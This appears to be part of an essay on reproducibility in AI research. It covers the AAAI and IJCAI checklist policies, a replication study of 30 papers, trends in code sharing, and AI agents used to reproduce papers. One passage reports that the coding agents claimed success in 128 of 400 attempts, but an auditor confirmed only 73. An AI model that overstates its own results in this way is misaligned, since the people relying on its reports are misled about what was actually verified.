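AAAI-21 asked authors to explain how their results supported their claims, which is close to item 18. By 2023, AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* had replaced this question with one about separating facts from opinions and another about background reading for readers less familiar with the subject. JAIR brought back the questions about claims, and also asks for the reasons behind every design choice and for long-term storage. On these points it is closer to the 2018 article than AAAI's checklist is.

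AAAI-26 also has a good deal that the 2018 list lacked:

- how the authors set random seeds
- how many runs lie behind each result
- how much results vary, and whether statistical tests support any claimed improvement
- how many hyperparameter values the authors tried, over what range, and how they chose the final ones
- the code that prepares the data, and comments in the code that refer to the relevant steps in the paper
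- seven questions on theory, covering assumptions, formal claims and proofs

These additions fix some of the most serious gaps in the 2018 list. Suppose a researcher trains the cat and dog program fifty times and reports only the best run. The 2018 list would have allowed this. At AAAI-26, the researcher would have to say whether the paper gives the number of runs and the variation between them, and a reviewer could check the answer against the paper.

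The theory questions go beyond the 2018 article, which was about experiments. One is whether experiments confirm all the theoretical claims. This question suits mathematical proofs poorly, but authors can answer that it does not apply.

The AAAI-26 list is better than the original for judging a machine learning result now, but worse for finding and reusing the work in ten years. That is understandable for a conference with a few months to choose its papers, though the list leaves out much of what Gil had brought over from the geosciences.

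### AAAI-27: promises no longer count

The 2027 conference, AAAI-27, has a much stricter rule about evidence. Reviewers can see the completed checklist and judge reproducibility from the materials in the submission, and their judgement contributes to the decision on the paper. They must not count a promise to release code or data after acceptance as evidence of reproducibility, and should assume that the material will never appear. Papers were due by 28 July 2026, and supplementary material and code by 31 July.

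The checklist's link to the acceptance decision may not be new, since López-Moreno and colleagues, writing in January 2026, already describe AAAI's assessment of it as contributing to acceptance. The bigger change is in how AAAI treats promises to release code. AAAI-26 asked whether the code was in an appendix and, separately, whether the authors would make it public on publication. An author who had submitted no code could still answer "yes" to the second question.

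The new rule seems justified. Authors have the strongest reason to share their code before a decision on their paper, and much less afterwards, when they are busy with the next one. The rule also partly solves the problem the 2018 article left open, because reviewers no longer have to guess whether a promise to share code is sincere.

AAAI expects all authors to join the pool of reviewers, so a team may have to hand unpublished code to a competitor. The 2018 article let authors explain why they could not share something, but AAAI-27's reproducibility guidelines list no acceptable reasons. A company with private data therefore depends on how much weight each reviewer gives to the missing data. The guidelines also cover only what reviewers receive and do not themselves require authors to publish the same files, so readers may have no code to run even when reviewers did.

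Even with all the files, reviewers can't always run the experiment. In his tutorial slides, Gundersen gives the example of a Facebook team that rebuilt AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself. Generating the practice games on a single graphics processor would have taken 15.5 years. In such cases reviewers can read the code and check that it matches the paper, but they have to trust the results.

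### IJCAI takes a softer line

IJCAI has gone the other way. In IJCAI's *Reproducibility*, the policy on its 2026 conference website, the organizers encourage authors to share code and data but do not strictly require it. Authors no longer have to submit a checklist. Reviewers instead choose one of three ratings:

- *Convincing*: the reviewer is sure that others could reproduce the results, perhaps with some effort. Code and data are available, the authors will release them on acceptance, or the paper gives good reasons for withholding them.
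- *Credible*: code or data is missing, but the description is good enough for an expert to reproduce the main results if given access to it.
- *Irreproducible*: important details are unclear, or important materials are missing without explanation.

A promise of later release can therefore help a paper get the top rating at IJCAI, but AAAI-27 gives no credit for it. IJCAI also tells reviewers not to treat missing code, data or full proofs as a key reason for rejection, and does not require them to look at supplementary material.

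The rating criteria are not entirely consistent. The definition above allows a paper with proprietary code to be rated convincing if the authors justify keeping the code private, but the accompanying checklist reserves that rating for papers that include all their code and will release it publicly. Two reviewers following the policy could therefore rate the same paper differently.

IJCAI's organizers give sensible reasons for their caution. Some programs are too large to check in the time available, some data is private, and authors may worry about protecting their ideas before publication. Their minimum standard is that results should be reproducible "in principle", meaning a reader could write a new version of the program from the description. That standard is close to the Data Reproducible and Method Reproducible degrees of 2018, while AAAI-27 pushes authors towards Experiment Reproducible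 work.

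## Later evidence on whether the advice works

Gundersen, who co-wrote the 2018 advice, also helped run its main test. Gundersen and colleagues tested the advice directly by trying to reproduce published results from 30 AI papers and seeing which kinds of documentation helped. They reported the results at AAAI's 2025 conference.

### Thirty papers, forty hours each

The team took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, using citation counts from January 2018. They looked for each paper's code and data in the paper and then online, and sorted the papers by what they found. Their four types resemble the 2018 degrees of reproducibility, but are numbered in reverse order and include one new type.

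| Type | What outsiders can get | Closest 2018 degree |
|---|---|---|
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | Experiment Reproducible |
| R3 Data | Text and data | Data Reproducible |
| R2 Code | Text and code | None |
| R1 Description | Text only | Method Reproducible |

R4 corresponds only loosely to Experiment Reproducible. A paper counted as R4 if the code for its method was public for even one experiment, whereas Experiment Reproducible research had to satisfy all 23 items on the 2018 checklist.

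The team rejected eight papers that needed new data or special hardware, including the one on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. If a paper had code, they ran it and wrote only the missing parts. Otherwise they wrote their own program from the description. They did not contact the original authors, because they thought the documentation should be enough.

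They counted each method run on each dataset as a separate experiment, and considered an experiment reproduced if it gave the same output or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if they reproduced every experiment they completed, and a partial success if they reproduced only some.

| Shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
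| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 50% |

These labels are generous. One paper counts as a success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and that one held up. Another counts as a partial success although only one of its 68 experiments held up and about seven failed. The team ran out of time on 12 papers and completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code.

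### How much the study shows about code and data

The gap between 86% and 33% is large, but it comes from only 22 papers. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, gives a probability of about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If only full successes count (5 of 7 against 1 of 15), the probability falls to about 0.004, though full success is easier when the team completes few of a paper's experiments.

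Authors also chose whether to share their code, and those who did may be more careful in general. When code was released, the team attempted only the experiments it covered. Sharing code probably makes a paper easier to reproduce, since code can clarify ambiguous descriptions of the implementation, which 12 of the 22 papers had. But the study cannot show how much it helps.

The team also recorded 20 types of problem and checked how often each occurred in papers they failed to reproduce. The table shows some of these problems.

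| Problem | Papers affected | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset found online differs from the one in the paper | 5 | 5 |
| No description of how the data was split | 4 | 4 |
| Processed version of the data not shared | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Hyperparameters or other settings missing | 6 | 2 |
| Code shared for the method but not the experiment | 5 | 1 |
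| Random seeds not specified | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear which version of the code was used | 3 | 0 |

Gundersen and colleagues conclude that good documentation of data is extremely important, while how well the code is documented matters little as long as the code is available. They also find no link between successful reproduction and sharing hyperparameters or describing the computing hardware. If they are right, the 2018 checklist rightly includes data and code, but the identifier it requires for the exact code version does little for reproducibility.

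The conclusion about code does not follow from this evidence. Most code problems are visible only when authors release their code, and six of the seven papers with code succeeded, so only one failure could be linked to such a problem. The result for random seeds shows that this evidence can mislead, because taken literally it suggests that authors should leave their seeds out. The evidence on hardware is even weaker, since none of the 20 problem types covers papers that failed to describe their hardware.

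The findings about data are hard to separate from the lack of code. Only one paper with code failed, so at least four of the five papers with a mismatched dataset had no usable public code. Releasing code might have shown which data those papers used. Still, a persistent identifier for the dataset could have prevented the mismatch.

The team also used the 20 problem types in a regression to predict whether a paper was reproducible, and it classified 91% of the papers correctly. But with 20 inputs, only 22 papers and no separate test set, this is very weak evidence that the problem types predict reproducibility.

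Much of the 2018 checklist remains untested, because none of the problem types concerns hypotheses, predictions, metadata or licences. Some of these, such as licences, may never improve reproduction rates, because they serve other purposes.

### Reproducing papers without their code

Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by writing the programs himself, without the original code. He succeeded with 63.5%, almost twice the rate that Gundersen's team achieved for papers that shared only their data. Gundersen's team points out that Raff worked on his papers over several years and chose ones relevant to a software library called JSAT, so he could build expertise in a fairly narrow area. The team covered a much broader range of topics with less specialist knowledge.

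Help from the original authors also seems to matter. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that Raff reproduced 85% of papers when the authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. They caution that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results would hold up. Overall, a skilled person with enough time can often reproduce results without the original code, which fits the 2018 article's view that full documentation mainly saves readers work.

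Reimplementing a method can also be a better test than running the original code. According to The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, if results can be reproduced only with the authors' code, the paper may not explain what made the method work, and the code may even contain bugs that improve the results. Raff and Farris (2023) similarly object that released code may not implement the method in the paper, in which case anyone who runs it will repeat the error.

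Gundersen and colleagues accept this, but reply that running the code shows only that a result is repeatable, and that people have to check and understand the code before calling the result reproducible. But their 86% comes mostly from running original code, so some of those successes could contain the original errors. They could have checked for such errors by also writing new programs for the same seven papers.

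More recent evidence suggests that papers and their code often disagree. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare the text and code of 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. The system found code for 87 papers, but for only 8% of the papers did it find the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these discrepancies and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

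### Did checklists make authors share more?

NeurIPS made its authors complete Pineau's checklist in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to 74.4%. But that year the conference also introduced a policy of expecting code from most accepted papers with new algorithms, and it ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Any of the three could have caused the rise, and Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

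Reviewers made limited use of the new material. About a third of them found the checklist answers useful, and when reviewers reported that code was available, they looked at it in 43% of cases. Some of the checklist answers were odd. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but for 36% they said that error bars did not apply.

Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check the text of 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, including AAAI and NeurIPS. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with public code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

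They then compared how fast seven kinds of documentation were improving before and after each conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional reproducibility statement. Documentation improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. At AAAI, code sharing grew by about 4.5 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.4 afterwards. Hardware descriptions were the exception, improving faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, their rate of improvement rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year.

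This is good evidence that checklists did not start the trend, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. If a checklist caused a large jump in one year and growth then continued at its old pace, a comparison of growth rates could miss the jump. Growth also has to slow once most authors comply, as with public datasets, which 91% of papers used by 2024. And ICML, another large machine learning conference, had only two years of data after the checklist. The hardware result suggests that checklists work best when authors can comply by adding a sentence.

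Coakley and colleagues also estimate, without having reproduced any papers, that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data by 86% and the share with only data by 33%, which are the reproduction rates from Gundersen's replication study. For 2024 this gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. The 86% rate comes from only seven papers (95% confidence interval about 49% to 97%), and the 33% rate from fifteen (about 15% to 58%). The increase in reproducibility is therefore a rough guess, although the increase in sharing is well established.

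Sharing seems to have kept growing. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found released code for at least 77% of them. Iversen and colleagues' figure is higher, at 87%, partly because they left out theoretical papers.

### Companies and closed models

In *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, Gundersen noted that companies release a lot of software, even though in his survey papers with industry authors shared less than academic papers. Coakley and colleagues find that this gap has since closed. From 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors were better documented than academic papers in most of their comparisons, although the difference over the whole decade was not statistically significant. They suggest that companies now publish less, and that what they publish may be closer to academic research.

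By 2025 Gundersen was more worried about academics' use of companies' products. He and his colleagues warn that many experiments study large language models whose code and training data are not public, so other researchers cannot investigate what caused the results and may find them almost impossible to reproduce.

The 2018 checklist does not deal with experiments that depend on a system the researcher doesn't control. A researcher who tests a commercial chatbot on logic puzzles can publish all their own materials, including the puzzles, the questions and the code that scores the answers. But if the company changes or withdraws the chatbot, nobody can repeat the experiment.

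Gundersen's recent work has this weakness too. He and Coakley's team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read their 56,800 papers, partly because they lacked the computing power to run open models in a reasonable time. They ran it five times on the same 400 papers. On most questions, its answers were the same every time for over 95% of papers, but on whether a paper described its experimental setup, they were the same for only 74%. The team published the model's answers and the supporting quotations on Zenodo. Like an execution trace, these let readers inspect the original run even if nobody can repeat it.

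### AI systems that reproduce papers

Gundersen, Gil and Aha expected AI systems to benefit from better documentation, and researchers now use such systems to reproduce papers. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that these projects measure success too differently for anyone to compare them. They propose a common structure that describes each paper by its hypotheses, the experiments that test them, and the interpretation of the results. Researchers could then score an automated system on how much of this structure it reproduces.

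To see whether a language model could extract the structure, they gave 20 papers to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each paper's first author to correct the output. The model captured all the hypotheses and experiments, at least roughly, in 75% of the papers. It did much worse on details. About 70% of the experimental results were wrong or missing, often because the paper showed them only in a graph. The model also had to infer most hypotheses, because AI researchers rarely state them. This gives researchers a new reason to follow the 2018 advice to put hypotheses first.

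Other researchers have gone further and asked AI agents, which can write and run programs on their own, to repeat the experiments. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have almost completely solved CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work. For their own benchmark, Salunkhe's team chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and picked one central result from each for the agents to reproduce. The best agent for each group of papers had these success rates:

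- 41% when the authors had released code, data and the trained model
- 27% when they had released code and data but no trained model
- 15% when they had released no code

Across all four agents, 22% of attempts succeeded for papers that came with the authors' code and 10% for papers that did not. The papers without code may also have been harder in other ways, but the pattern matches the 2025 replication study. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so the rates do not measure what the best AI systems can do.

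Poor documentation caused some of the difficulty. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the text. The agents also made mistakes. Most often, they wrote a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. They claimed success in 128 of their 400 attempts, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73.

In a much larger effort in the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12%. It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because code or data was missing, or because participants had run only a small version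 of the experiment.

Some of the reported errors were not errors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a case in which the organizers withdrew a finding because the agent had compared running times in different units. Agents have made it much easier to attempt a reproduction, but people still have to check what the agents report.

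Dong and colleagues tried to avoid such misunderstandings by asking authors for better instructions. At STAI-X, a 2026 conference, authors completed a checklist for each experimental table and figure in the 36 accepted papers. They gave the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and the reasons someone might be unable to reproduce it. An agent then ran what it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

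The agent could not reproduce 85 of the 133 tables and figures, but it judged that 68 of these needed no action from the authors. Private data or a very long running time, for instance, can prevent a full check even when nobody has made a mistake. The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the text. The authors had to resolve these problems before the conference would publish their papers. All 20 were closed, although some results remained unverified.

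The 2018 article did not specify who should judge authors' reasons for not sharing something. At STAI-X, reviewers judged these reasons using evidence from an attempt to run the code. The checklist also links each result to the command that produces it, as a workflow would.
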